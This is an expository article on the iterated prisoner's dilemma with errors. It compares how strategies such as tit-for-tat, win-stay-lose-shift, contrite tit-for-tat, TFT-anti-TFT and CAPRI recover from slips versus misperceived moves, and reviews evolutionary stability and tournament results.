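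Suppose two win-stay-lose-shift players are taking turns and cooperating when Alice misreads Bob's move and defects. Her defection doesn't match Bob's last move, so he defects too. Alice now sees two defections and cooperates. Bob sees that her cooperation doesn't match his defection, so he defects again. Alice sees the same mismatch and defects, and Bob then sees two defections and cooperates. Their combined moves repeat the pattern D, D, C until someone makes another error, so they never get the two cooperative moves in a row that they need to resume cooperation. If we model the game as a Markov chain whose states are the last two moves, each column of the transition matrix adds up to 1, as it does for tit-for-tat. The long-run cooperation rate under win-stay-lose-shift is therefore one half at any ε above zero.

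Alternating moves don't reduce the long-run cooperation rate under generous tit-for-tat. The moves now form one chain of copying instead of two, but Alice's chance of cooperating still depends only on Bob's last move, so the formula for x stays the same. This fits with a more general result from Park and colleagues, who find that every memory-1 strategy that sustains full cooperation in equilibrium has to randomise in alternating games with errors, whereas in simultaneous games win-stay-lose-shift is stable if errors are rare enough and b is large enough compared with c.

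Another way to build on win-stay-lose-shift is to track matches for longer. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) studies a strategy called CORE, whose players keep an index that normally rises by one when the two moves match and falls by one when they differ. Two CORE players with the same threshold can correct errors, and they cooperate more than pairs using "all-or-none" strategies, the family that includes win-stay-lose-shift. But the index has no fixed memory length, so if Alice misreads a move, her index and Bob's may still differ long afterwards. The guarantee that private records agree again after m rounds therefore doesn't cover CORE.

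### Tit-for-two-tats

A player can also avoid retaliation by waiting for more evidence. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two apparent defections in a row, so one misreading has no effect unless the same player misreads the next move too or the partner really defects. If players misread each move with a small probability ε, the chance of two misreadings in a row is about ε², and such a pair usually leads to a single defection that the partner does not retaliate against.

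The Markov chain used to find the long-run cooperation rate tracks how many defections in a row each player believes she has just seen (none, one, or at least two), so it has nine states for the pair. Solving it gives a cooperation rate of 0.9999 at ε = 1% and 0.986 at ε = 10%. The players rarely fall into mutual defection, where each keeps seeing the other defect, and a single favourable misreading usually gets them out.

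The table compares calculated cooperation rates for two players who use the same strategy and move simultaneously. The second column counts both players' defections and applies when errors are rare.

| Strategy | Average defections per misreading | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1/(2ε) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3 | 0.971 | 0.756 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.5 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.917 |
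| Tit-for-two-tats | ε | 0.9999 | 0.986 |

Multiplying the second column by ε gives the approximate share of moves that are defections. For tit-for-tat, ε cancels out, which leaves one half.

Tit-for-two-tats does best in this comparison only because both players use it. A partner can exploit it by predicting exactly how much it will tolerate. It falls into a losing loop against win-stay-lose-shift, as Yi and colleagues found, and it also loses to a player who defects every other round. Without errors, it never sees two defections in a row, so it always cooperates. The exploiter earns 3 and 2 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 0.5. Misreadings offer little protection. At ε = 10%, the tit-for-two-tats player mistakes cooperation for defection often enough to defect 9% of the time, but the exploiter still averages 2.23, more than the 1.97 he would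 earn by using tit-for-two-tats himself.

The same strategy of defecting every other round earns less than steady cooperation against generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.5. The generous player cooperates in the rounds when its partner defects, but has an even chance of retaliating in the next round. Without errors, the partner averages 1.75 per round, compared with 2 for always cooperating. The generous player forgives about as readily, but at random, so its partner can't predict which defections will go unpunished.

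Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy "efficient" if two players who both use it cooperate almost all the time as errors become rare, and "defensible" if no partner can earn more than its user in the long run when there are no errors. Generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-two-tats are efficient. Tit-for-tat is defensible but not efficient. Of the 65,536 memory-2 strategies, Murase and Baek count 7,639 that are efficient and 2,144 that are defensible, but only eight that are both. No memory-1 strategy is both. Their count concerns slips, so it doesn't guarantee that the same strategies recover from misreadings.

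### When a misreading differs from a slip

For tit-for-tat players, slips and misreadings produce the same chain, because either error makes a player do the opposite of what her partner just did. An observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell which kind of error the players were making.

Generosity breaks this equivalence. A player who misreads a cooperative move may forgive the defection she thinks she saw, so that no defection takes place. If she slips, she has already defected, and it's up to her partner to forgive. With slips at rate e instead of misreadings, the long-run cooperation rate is

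[q + e(1 − 2q)] / [q + 2e(1 − q)].

At q = 0.5, the cooperation rate with slips is 0.980 for e = 1% and 0.833 for e = 10%, compared with 0.990 and 0.917 with misreadings. Each slip leads to two defections on average, counting the slip itself, and each misreading leads to one. The difference is larger for tit-for-two-tats. Its cooperation rate is 0.986 with 10% misreadings, but must be 0.9 or lower with 10% slips, since even a player who always means to cooperate fails one time in ten.

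Misreadings can also be worse than slips. Under the memory-1 version of grim trigger, misreadings alone can never end mutual defection, so the long-run cooperation rate is zero. If the players also slipped, both might occasionally cooperate by accident in the same round and resume cooperation.

With win-stay-lose-shift, how misreadings compare with slips depends on whether players can misremember their own moves. El Seidy and colleagues let a player mistake her partner's last move with probability ε and her own with probability λε, where λ would usually be less than 1. If λ = 0, misreadings have the same effect as slips, because either error reverses the player's next move. If λ is larger, she can misjudge whether the moves matched in two ways, so her error rate rises to about (1 + λ)ε. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the cooperation rate from 0.971 to 0.943 at ε = 1%, and from 0.756 to 0.631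 at ε = 10%. It doesn't lower cooperation for tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat players, because they never use their own last move.

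## What if a strategy corrects only the mistakes it knows it made?

A player who slips knows that she defected against a cooperator. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift don't use this knowledge, since neither takes account of who was at fault. Under strategies that do use it, a player makes amends for her own wrongful defections but punishes her partner's, so she can repair a slip without letting anyone exploit her. But a player who misreads a move doesn't know she has made a mistake. In the examples below, both players again use the same strategy, with slips at rate e and misreadings at rate ε.

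### Contrite tit-for-tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in 1986. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund set out its rules in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997). After every round, each player has either good or bad standing, and a player is "provoked" if her own standing is good and her partner's is bad.

- A player who cooperates gets good standing.
- A player who defects when provoked keeps her good standing.
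- A player who defects in any other situation gets bad standing.

Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and after that defects only when provoked. Suppose Alice slips in round 1.

| Round | Actual moves (Alice, Bob) | Standing afterwards, as both see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (slip), C | Alice bad, Bob good |
| 2 | C, D | Both good |
| 3 | C, C | Both good |

Bob is provoked, so he defects in round 2 without losing his good standing. Alice, who has bad standing, accepts the punishment and cooperates, which restores her standing. In round 3 neither has anything left to punish. Each has earned 3 once and −1 once, for a total of 2, which is 2 less than steady cooperation would have given them.

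Sugden showed that this strategy is evolutionarily stable if players occasionally slip, meaning that a rare newcomer who plays differently does worse. Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) reports the same property for a modified tit-for-tat, but also for unconditional defection. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod compared remedies for noise. Generous tit-for-tat did well against players who had not adapted to noise, but among players who had, the contrite version was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. They modeled noise as random errors in carrying out a choice, so their result applies to slips.

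Misreadings are another matter. Here Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation in round 1 for a defection.

| Round | Actual moves (Alice, Bob) | Standing according to Alice | Standing according to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | Bob bad (false) | Both good |
| 2 | D, C | Both good | Alice bad |
| 3 | C, D | Bob bad | Both good |
| 4 | D, C | Both good | Alice bad |

Alice believes that Bob provoked her, so she thinks her defection in round 2 was justified and expects him to accept it. Bob saw an unprovoked defection, so he punishes it in round 3 and expects her to accept that. Neither ever feels contrite. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of cooperation between sides with conflicting accounts of their history, describes the same impasse, in which nobody apologises because each side thinks the other owes the apology. The players take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would, and each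 earns 1 per round.

If nobody slips, contrite tit-for-tat is the same as tit-for-tat. A player who follows the rule defects only when provoked, so she always considers herself in good standing. She therefore sees any defection by her partner as unjustified and defects in response. This means the earlier results for tit-for-tat also apply here. If each move can be misread as the other, the players cooperate in half of their moves, however rare the misreadings are.

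In one respect contrite tit-for-tat is worse. Because standing can depend on moves from long ago, the disagreement need not end after m rounds. Boerlijst and colleagues give the example of a long run of alternating defections, in which only the player who started it has bad standing. Alice and Bob could agree about every move in the last hundred rounds and still disagree about who was retaliating. (Arbitration tit-for-tat, which also uses standing, has them ask a third party.)

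Slips can end the alternation. In each round, one player is due to defect, and if that player slips and cooperates, both players are then in good standing in both records. If the other player slips instead, both defect for a round, and then the alternation resumes. The alternation lasts about 1/e rounds, or 100 rounds at e = 1%, if there are no further misreadings.

Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a related but stricter strategy called Remorse, which cooperates only if the player has bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. A slip disrupts cooperation for three rounds before Remorse repairs it, but a misreading leaves two Remorse players in a four-round cycle in which one defects alone, both defect, the other defects alone, and both defect again. At the standard payoffs they earn 0.5 per round, half of what contrite players earn while they alternate.

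### TFT-anti-TFT

Yi and colleagues wanted a strategy that repairs slips using only the remembered moves, without any notion of standing. They checked every memory-2 strategy against three criteria. As described earlier, a strategy is efficient if two users of it keep cooperating despite rare slips, and defensible if no partner can earn more than the user. To test defensibility, they required the user's total payoff to be at least as high as her partner's in any cycle of states her rule allows. The third criterion, distinguishability, requires the user to earn strictly more than a partner who always cooperates.

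Together, the first two criteria make a cooperative equilibrium. At the standard payoffs, two players can't average more than 2 each per round. A partner who never earns more than the strategy's user therefore can't average more than 2, and he can get 2 by adopting the same strategy. The third criterion, which looks unkind, keeps unconditional cooperators from earning as much as everybody else. If they did, their numbers could grow by chance until defectors had plenty of people to exploit.

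Only four memory-2 strategies meet all three criteria, and they differ only in what a player does after both players have slipped in the same round. Yi and colleagues chose the version that recovers from this too, and it turned out to have a simple description. Alice normally plays tit-for-tat. If her last move was a mistake by the standards of tit-for-tat, she switches to anti-tit-for-tat and does the opposite of Bob's last move. She switches back once both have cooperated, or if Bob keeps defecting while she cooperates. After a slip by Alice, the game goes like this:

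| Round | Actual moves (Alice, Bob) | Alice is playing | Bob is playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (slip), C | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| 2 | D, D | Anti-tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| 3 | C, D | Anti-tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| 4 | C, C | Anti-tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| 5 | C, C | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |

Alice's second defection wrongs Bob again, but it helps restore cooperation. If she cooperated in round 2 instead, Bob would still defect in that round, and her last two rounds would look exactly like ordinary tit-for-tat retaliation, which would have her defect in round 3. Defecting twice and then cooperating twice brings her to a pair of rounds after which both players keep cooperating. Each has defected twice, so neither comes out ahead. They lose three rounds of mutual cooperation, one more than under contrite tit-for-tat.

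If Bob always cooperates, he never retaliates, and Alice keeps doing the opposite of what he does. She earns 3 per round and he earns −1 until one of them slips, so the strategy meets the third criterion. It remains safe for Alice because only her own slip can start the repair. Bob can't trigger the repair, even if she tells him in advance exactly what she will do.

Now suppose Alice misreads Bob's move in round 1. The moves below follow from the full list of moves that Yi and colleagues give.

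| Round | Actual moves (Alice, Bob) | Alice's record | Bob's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, D (false) | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, D | C, D |

Alice could have repaired the damage in round 3, when a correct record of round 1 would have switched her to anti-tit-for-tat. But according to the record she has, tit-for-tat required her defection, so she sees no mistake to correct and keeps playing tit-for-tat. By the time she chooses her move for round 4, the false entry has dropped out of her memory and the two records agree. But the remembered rounds now contain one defection by each player, and in that state TFT-anti-TFT plays plain tit-for-tat.

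The same thing happens if Alice defects without knowing it, for example when she thinks she has sent Bob money but the transfer failed. In her record, both players cooperated and then Bob defected without provocation.

### Waiting for a slip

Once Alice and Bob are alternating, a slip by either of them restores cooperation. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both have cooperated, and both continue to do so. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, that player recognises the mistake and starts to repair it, and mutual cooperation returns two rounds later. Since either player may slip, the average wait is about 1/(2e) rounds, or 50 rounds at e = 1%, which is half the wait under contrite tit-for-tat.

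Another unfavourable misreading during the alternation can push the players into mutual defection. This hardly changes the wait for mutual cooperation to return, because one slip is enough to end mutual defection too. If one player cooperates by accident, both cooperate in the next round.

The survival rule makes it possible to put numbers on the condition that Yi and colleagues set, and that Murase and Baek repeat, that misreadings be much rarer than slips. Suppose players misread cooperation but never defection. Cooperation then lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds and recovery takes about 1/(2e), so the players spend a share

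e/(e + ε)

of their time cooperating. This is a calculation from the list of moves and not a result that Yi and colleagues report. It gives 91% for e = 1% and ε = 0.1%, and 50% whenever the two rates are equal.

Oddly, misreadings do more harm when players slip less often. In the table, the misreading rate stays at 0.1% while the slip rate falls. In the last column, players also mistake defection for cooperation, as often as the reverse.

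| Slip rate e | Share cooperating, if players misread only cooperation | Share cooperating, if players misread both moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 31% |
| 0 | 0% | 25% |

Like tit-for-tat players, players who never slip depend on favourable misreadings to end the alternation, and they cooperate the same 25% of the time.

Slips help only up to a point. The estimate counts rounds spent repairing slips as cooperation, and those rounds add up when slips are frequent. Players lose three rounds of cooperation directly to each slip, and another one and a half on average because a second slip at the wrong moment during the repair can leave them alternating or stuck in mutual defection. Including these losses lowers the 91% in the first row to about 84%, which is roughly the best the strategy can do at a misreading rate of 0.1%. The ideal slip rate is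 about √ε/3, or close to 1% here.

At ε = 1%, even the ideal slip rate gives only about 60% cooperation on this rough estimate. Two generous tit-for-tat players who forgive half of all defections cooperate 98% of the time without needing any slips. A player who means to retaliate but cooperates by mistake has in effect forgiven her partner, so TFT-anti-TFT players depend on unintended forgiveness, which happens only when they slip. If Alice and Bob slipped on purpose when retaliating, they would be playing a version of generous tit-for-tat, which a hostile partner could exploit.

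The ratio of slips to misreadings has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot. Someone who pays bills by hand may forget a payment more often than the recipient overlooks one. When favours are hard to see or to value, misreadings seem likely to be more common than slips, in which case the condition fails.

### CAPRI

A longer memory allows a quicker repair. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search the memory-3 strategies and found about 7 trillion that are both efficient and defensible. About 4.3 trillion of these also meet the third criterion. They counted 839 ways in which those strategies return to cooperation after a mistake. The shortest takes two rounds, and about a fifth of the strategies use it. Murase and Baek picked one strategy from this group that they could explain in plain language and named it CAPRI after its five rules.

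1. **Cooperate** if both players cooperated in the last three rounds.
2. **Accept** punishment after defecting by mistake, by continuing to cooperate.
3. **Punish** a partner who breaks off mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. **Recover** cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. **Otherwise** defect.

If Alice defects by mistake, Bob punishes her once while she cooperates, and then both resume cooperation, just as under contrite tit-for-tat. Remembering a third round protects Alice from exploitation. With only two rounds of memory, she would have to cooperate whenever those rounds contained one defection by each player, and Bob could repeatedly exploit this with a pattern of defections.

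The next table applies CAPRI's list of moves to the usual misreading, in which Alice takes Bob's cooperation in round 1 for a defection.

| Round | Actual moves (Alice, Bob) | Alice's reason | Bob's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 2 | D, C | Punish Bob | Cooperate |
| 3 | C, D | Punishment finished | Punish Alice |
| 4 | D, C | No rule fits, so defect | Punishment finished |
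| 5 | D, D | No rule fits, so defect | No rule fits, so defect |
| 6 | D, D | No rule fits, so defect | No rule fits, so defect |

Each player punishes once and then cooperates, but Alice does so one round before Bob. In round 3, she cooperates and Bob defects. Her rules allow for a partner who defects once and accepts his punishment, but not for one who then defects again, so in round 4 she falls back on rule 5. The same happens to Bob one round later. By round 5 their records agree, as they must after three rounds, but under their rules those records lead both players to defect.

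Murase and Baek describe CAPRI as closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat, because a player who sees anything unexpected stops cooperating. Unlike grim trigger, CAPRI allows players to return to cooperation. If either player slips and cooperates during mutual defection, rule 4 applies to both, and they cooperate from the next round on. The average wait for such a slip is again 1/(2e) rounds, but players earn nothing during mutual defection, whereas alternating players earn 1 per round. At e = 1%, one misreading therefore loses each CAPRI player about 100 in payoffs, compared with about 50 for each TFT-anti-TFT player. If slips and misreadings are equally common and players misread only cooperation, CAPRI players average about 1 per round and TFT-anti-TFT players about 1.33, ignoring payoffs lost while repairing slips.

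A favourable misreading doesn't restore cooperation between CAPRI players either. Suppose Alice, during mutual defection, mistakes one of Bob's defections for cooperation. Rule 4 has her cooperate in the next round, while Bob, who saw nothing unusual, defects. Bob sees her cooperation and cooperates one round later, but by then she has gone back to defecting, and mutual defection resumes. Escaping mutual defection through misreadings alone takes at least two close together, for example if both players make this mistake in the same round, and the chance of that is of order ε². Since a single misreading is enough to end cooperation, two CAPRI players who never slip would spend almost no time cooperating, and even less if misreadings were rarer.

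### More than two players

*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021) extends the five rules to groups. Each of n players either keeps a token or puts it into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than n and divides it equally among the players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the token.

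In the group version of CAPRI, players remember the last 2n − 1 rounds and count each player's defections since everyone last cooperated. Those who have defected most accept punishment from the others until the counts are equal. A single slip takes two rounds to repair, whatever the size of the group. Murase and Baek calculated that if slips were the only errors and happened at a rate of one in 10,000, everyone would be cooperating 99.9% of the time in groups of two, 99.7% in groups of three and 97.8% in groups of four.

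Players are much less likely to return to cooperation from full defection. They resume cooperating only if all but one of them cooperated in the last round, so n − 1 players have to cooperate by mistake at once. Any of the n players can be the one who does not make this mistake, so the chance is about n × e^(n−1) per round.

Murase and Baek say that the group version can also correct perception errors if these are rare enough. The disagreement disappears once everyone is defecting, and the players then escape with a probability that their discussion puts at order eⁿ. This doesn't match the figure of n × e^(n−1), which they derive elsewhere in the same paper. The derived figure looks like the right one, since for two players it gives 2e, in agreement with the trace above. At e = 1%, the two versions imply these average waits:

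| Players | Wait if the chance is n × e^(n−1) | Wait if the chance is eⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| 3 | about 3,300 rounds | 1 million rounds |
| 4 | 250,000 rounds | 100 million rounds |

In either version, each additional player multiplies the wait by a factor approaching 1/e, where e is the slip rate, so rarer slips again make the wait longer. Three players who each slip once in 10,000 moves cooperate 99.7% of the time when there are no misreadings, but they would need an average of about 33 million rounds to recover from a single misreading.

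Larger groups also have more chances for error. Suppose each of three players can misread each of the other two with probability ε per round. A misreading then happens about every 1/(6ε) rounds. With a slip rate of e = 1%, ε must be below about six in a million for the group to cooperate 90% of the time. For two players with the same slip rate, the limit is about one in 900. In a group of n ≥ 3 players, misreadings must therefore be much rarer than n − 1 slips in the same round, not just much rarer than single slips.

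A cleverer strategy can't shorten the wait by much and stay safe. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (Murase and Baek, 2018) shows that under any defensible strategy, the chance of escaping full defection is at most of order e^(n−1). Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie are all defecting and Charlie cooperates by mistake. Alice still sees Bob defecting, and for all she knows he will always defect, so cooperating would expose her to exploitation. Bob has the same worry about Alice. A player can safely join in only when everyone else has cooperated.

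### Why an unexploitable rule can't forgive a misreading

Tit-for-tat, TFT-anti-TFT and CAPRI all fail to recover from a misreading unless a player makes another error, because all three are defensible.

At the standard payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 more than her partner in that round, and players who make the same move earn the same amount. The gap between their total payoffs therefore depends only on how many times each has defected. Suppose two players who have been cooperating use the same defensible strategy, and Alice misreads one of Bob's moves as a defection. Suppose they then return to steady cooperation without further error, after Alice has defected a times and Bob b times.

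Suppose Alice defects a times and Bob defects b times before they return to steady cooperation. Alice's record shows b + 1 defections by Bob because it includes the false one. A defensible strategy never lets its user leave steady cooperation and return to it at a loss, because a partner could then repeat the cycle forever. So a must be at least b + 1 by Alice's record, and b must be at least a by Bob's record, which is correct. These conditions can't both hold, so the players can't return to steady cooperation.

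The argument holds for any limited memory length, so it rules out recovery without a second error for all 7 trillion efficient and defensible memory-3 strategies and for any such strategies with longer memories. It also explains which further errors help. A favourable misreading can cancel the false entry in a player's record. A player who slips has departed from her own rule, so it no longer guarantees that she breaks even by her own record, and she can end up accepting a loss she would otherwise have refused.

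A longer memory does help with slips, and *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* proves why. Suppose that Alice's strategy restores cooperation even after a player slips k times in a row, but that she remembers only the last k rounds. Her partners can defect first and keep defecting until she defects too. Then they start cooperating, exactly as they would if Alice had just slipped and they were the injured party. She no longer remembers how the trouble began, so her strategy leads everyone back to cooperation. Her partners keep what they gained from defecting first, and they can repeat the trick indefinitely. If she remembers more than k rounds, she can see that they started it and refuse. After a misreading, however, a longer memory only preserves the mistake about who defected first.

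In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek describe a dilemma between being a "partner" and being a "rival", who never earns less than the other player. Alice has to forgive Bob's accidental defections to be a partner and punish his deliberate ones to be a rival, but she doesn't know which are which. Strategies like CAPRI can be both when the only errors are slips, because a player who slipped can show it was an accident by accepting punishment. A player whose cooperation was mistaken for defection has no reason to accept punishment.

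A strategy can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium without being defensible. To discourage Bob from defecting, Alice only has to make sure that it earns him less than cooperating would, even if he still earns more than she does. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a strategy called Prudent Pavlov that works this way. It resembles win-stay-lose-shift, but after any defection its users both defect for two rounds before they cooperate again. A player keeps count by attaching one of two labels to her own defections, and she doesn't track her partner's standing.

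If Alice misreads Bob's cooperation under Prudent Pavlov, she defects alone in the next round, both defect for two rounds, and both then cooperate. The misreading disrupts cooperation for three rounds, and no second mistake is needed to restore it. Under Boerlijst and colleagues' condition, the strategy is evolutionarily stable at the standard payoffs if the probability of another round is above about 0.37. But it isn't defensible, because against a partner who always defects, Alice cooperates every third round and averages −1/3 per round for as long as the game lasts. Her partner averages 1, less than the 2 he would have earned by cooperating. A contrite tit-for-tat player would have lost only the first round to him.

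## Which strategies spread when misperception is common?

Two players who use the same strategy may recover quickly from a misreading, but the strategy can still die out if players who use a different one earn more. Evolutionary game theorists study this with a model population in which players meet at random and strategies that earn more become more common, as happens when people copy successful players or successful animals leave more offspring. A rare new strategy "invades" if it earns more against the existing players than they earn against each other.

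Suppose everyone uses generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability q, and misreads moves at rate ε. Bob is a newcomer deciding whether to cooperate with Alice. Cooperating costs him 1 and raises the chance that she cooperates next round by (1 − q)(1 − 2ε). Her cooperation is worth 3 to him, and his move has no later effect, because she reacts only to his last move. Cooperating therefore pays if

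3(1 − q)(1 − 2ε) > 1.

If this condition holds, Bob does best by always cooperating, and otherwise by always defecting. Defectors cannot invade as long as q is below 0.66 at ε = 1%, or below 0.58 at ε = 10%. The lower limits quoted earlier come from Boyd and Mathew's model, which differs from this one. With q = 0, which is plain tit-for-tat, defectors cannot invade until a third of moves are misread.

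Whenever the condition keeps defectors out, it also makes unconditional cooperation the best reply, so it lets unconditional cooperators in. The table gives average payoffs per round in a long game with the standard payoffs.

| Residents | Misreading rate | Residents earn | A lone cooperator earns | A lone defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1% | 1.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10% | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
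| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.5 | 1% | 1.980 | 1.985 | 1.52 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.5 | 10% | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1% | 1.94 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 10% | 1.51 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Of these three strategies, only win-stay-lose-shift keeps out both constant defectors and constant cooperators. It cooperates with either of them half the time, at any misreading rate. Against a constant defector, it switches between cooperating and defecting. Against a constant cooperator, it repeats its last move until a misreading makes it switch, so it exploits the cooperator for half the game. But its advantage over defectors shrinks as misreadings lower the payoffs its users get from each other, and disappears at ε = 10.3%.

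### Cooperators first, then defectors

Unconditional cooperators do not directly harm the residents, but defectors earn 3 per round against these cooperators. An invasion is called indirect if it depends on an earlier newcomer making it possible.

Without errors, unconditional cooperators can spread in a tit-for-tat population only by chance, because everybody cooperates and earns 2. Their share of the population drifts up and down, and if it rises above two thirds, defectors earn more than 2 and spread.

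Misreadings give cooperators an advantage in a tit-for-tat population, where they could otherwise spread only by luck. At ε = 1%, they earn almost twice as much as the residents and spread until they make up about 99% of the population. A lone defector entering that population earns 2.97. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.5 resists cooperators better, since they stop spreading at about 48%. But a defector who arrives at that point still earns 2.23, while everyone else earns 1.99.

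Whether reciprocators can come back afterwards also depends on the error rate. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, considers a population of 30 containing only tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments: 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. When players both slip and misread at a rate of 2%, two tit-for-tat players are enough to outscore 28 defectors, averaging 1.10 against the defectors' 1.07. At 20%, tit-for-tat loses from any starting mix. Even a single defector among 29 tit-for-tat players earns 2.27, compared with their 2.22.

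Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argue in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that, without errors, every strategy that doesn't randomise is open to indirect invasion by some combination of newcomers. For example, tit-for-two-tats is indistinguishable from tit-for-tat while everybody cooperates. Suppose a few players then join who defect in the first round and play tit-for-tat from then on. They fall into alternating retaliation with the tit-for-tat players, and each player averages 1 per round. With the tit-for-two-tats players they cooperate from round 2, and each player gets 2 per round. Tit-for-two-tats therefore spreads, though it had no advantage before the third strategy appeared.

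The argument relies on situations that never arise among the residents. Two strategies that differ only in how they handle an unprovoked defection earn the same until somebody defects. If players sometimes make mistakes, every sequence of moves eventually occurs, and such differences affect payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can then be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence.

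This fix doesn't extend straightforwardly to misreadings. Contrite tit-for-tat is stable when players make the wrong move by mistake, but when their only errors are misreadings, cooperators can invade it as easily as they can invade plain tit-for-tat. The condition also becomes hard to apply, because it depends on what is best after a given sequence of moves, and Alice and Bob may remember different sequences.

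### Noisy tournaments

In a computer tournament, the strategies stay fixed and their scores are added up, so the result depends heavily on who enters. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original code of the 63 entries and replayed the tournament 25,000 times without errors. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has rules for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Those rules were rarely needed because most entries were cooperative and none made mistakes. Knight and colleagues also report that several lesser-known entries do well once noise is added, and that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

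In 1984, Axelrod described rerunning his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread any given move by the other. Players defected much more, but tit-for-tat still came first. It often got into long runs of retaliation, but another misreading often ended them, while many of its rivals were less forgiving and stayed stuck. Tit-for-tat's win is consistent with its poor record against itself, because the other entries coped even worse with misperception.

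Tit-for-tat came eighth out of thirteen in a tournament that Bendor, Kramer and Stout held in 1991. The winner, Nice-and-Forgiving, kept cooperating as long as its partner cooperated often enough. It retaliated if the partner fell below that threshold, but it returned to full cooperation before the partner did, provided that the partner met some minimum level of cooperation. Ioannou points out that, because of this generosity, Nice-and-Forgiving earned less than its partner in every pairing. A strategy called Vigilant, which retaliated sharply against anything short of full cooperation, outscored every partner but finished last because both players did badly in its pairings.

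Ioannou describes the noise only as "random shocks". Vigilant had to infer how fully its partner was cooperating, which suggests that the shocks distorted what players observed. If so, the tournament concerns misperception. Ioannou doubts that the result generalises, because the same generosity would do worse in a population with more exploiters.

### Evolved automata

The results of a tournament depend on which strategies are entered. Evolutionary simulations avoid this problem by letting the mix of strategies change, though Axelrod's 1987 simulation still bred strategies against a fixed set of eight opponents. Miller's 1996 simulation bred small finite-state machines against each other, as did Ioannou's 2013 study.

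Each of Ioannou's machines has up to eight internal states and is encoded as a string of 25 digits. A run starts with 30 random machines, and each plays 200 rounds against every other machine and against a copy of itself. The 20 with the highest scores survive, and altered copies of successful machines replace the other ten. Each run lasts 500 generations, and Ioannou did 30 runs for each error rate.

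As errors became more common, the surviving machines used fewer states, were less likely to answer cooperation with cooperation, and were more likely to answer defection with defection. When both kinds of error occurred at 1%, the winners varied, but all responded to their partners' moves. At higher rates, unconditional defection, which ignores the partner's moves, took over.

| Errors allowed | Rate at which unconditional defection won about half the runs |
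|---|---|
| Slips and misreadings, each at this rate | 2% |
| Misreadings only | 3.8% to 3.9% |
| Slips only | 5.3% |

Ioannou suggests that defection takes over sooner when players make both kinds of error because two sources of uncertainty add randomness. A simpler reason may be that the errors add up. A tit-for-tat player who slips 2% of the time and misreads 2% of the time makes the wrong move 3.9% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which defection takes over when players only misread.

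Misreadings help an unconditional defector because they cause its partners to cooperate with it by mistake, while slips sometimes make the defector itself cooperate. Ioannou also found lower average payoffs with misreadings than with slips at the same rate, and concludes that people should reduce perception errors first. However, part of that difference comes directly from accidental cooperation. At these payoffs, two unconditional defectors average 1.12 per round if they slip 4% of the time, but 1 if they only misread. Higher payoffs with slips therefore don't necessarily mean that the machines had evolved to be more cooperative.

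These thresholds are approximate and depend on the model's settings. Unconditional defection won 13 of the 30 runs at 3.8% and 18 at 3.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. More frequent mutations also strongly favoured defection. The payoffs probably matter most. Under Axelrod's payoffs, a defector who meets win-stay-lose-shift earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3. Two cooperators earn the same, so win-stay-lose-shift has no margin for error. Under the standard payoffs used here, the defector would average 1.5 and the cooperators 2.

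The same coincidence explains much of Ioannou's 2014 study, which uses the same payoffs and compares only three strategies: always defecting, always cooperating and win-stay-lose-shift. Players make unintended moves, misread their partner's move and misread their own move, all at the same rate. Defection does best against every opponent at low error rates, win-stay-lose-shift at intermediate rates and unconditional cooperation at high rates. At those high rates, however, players mostly do the opposite of what they intend, so the "cooperators" mostly defect.

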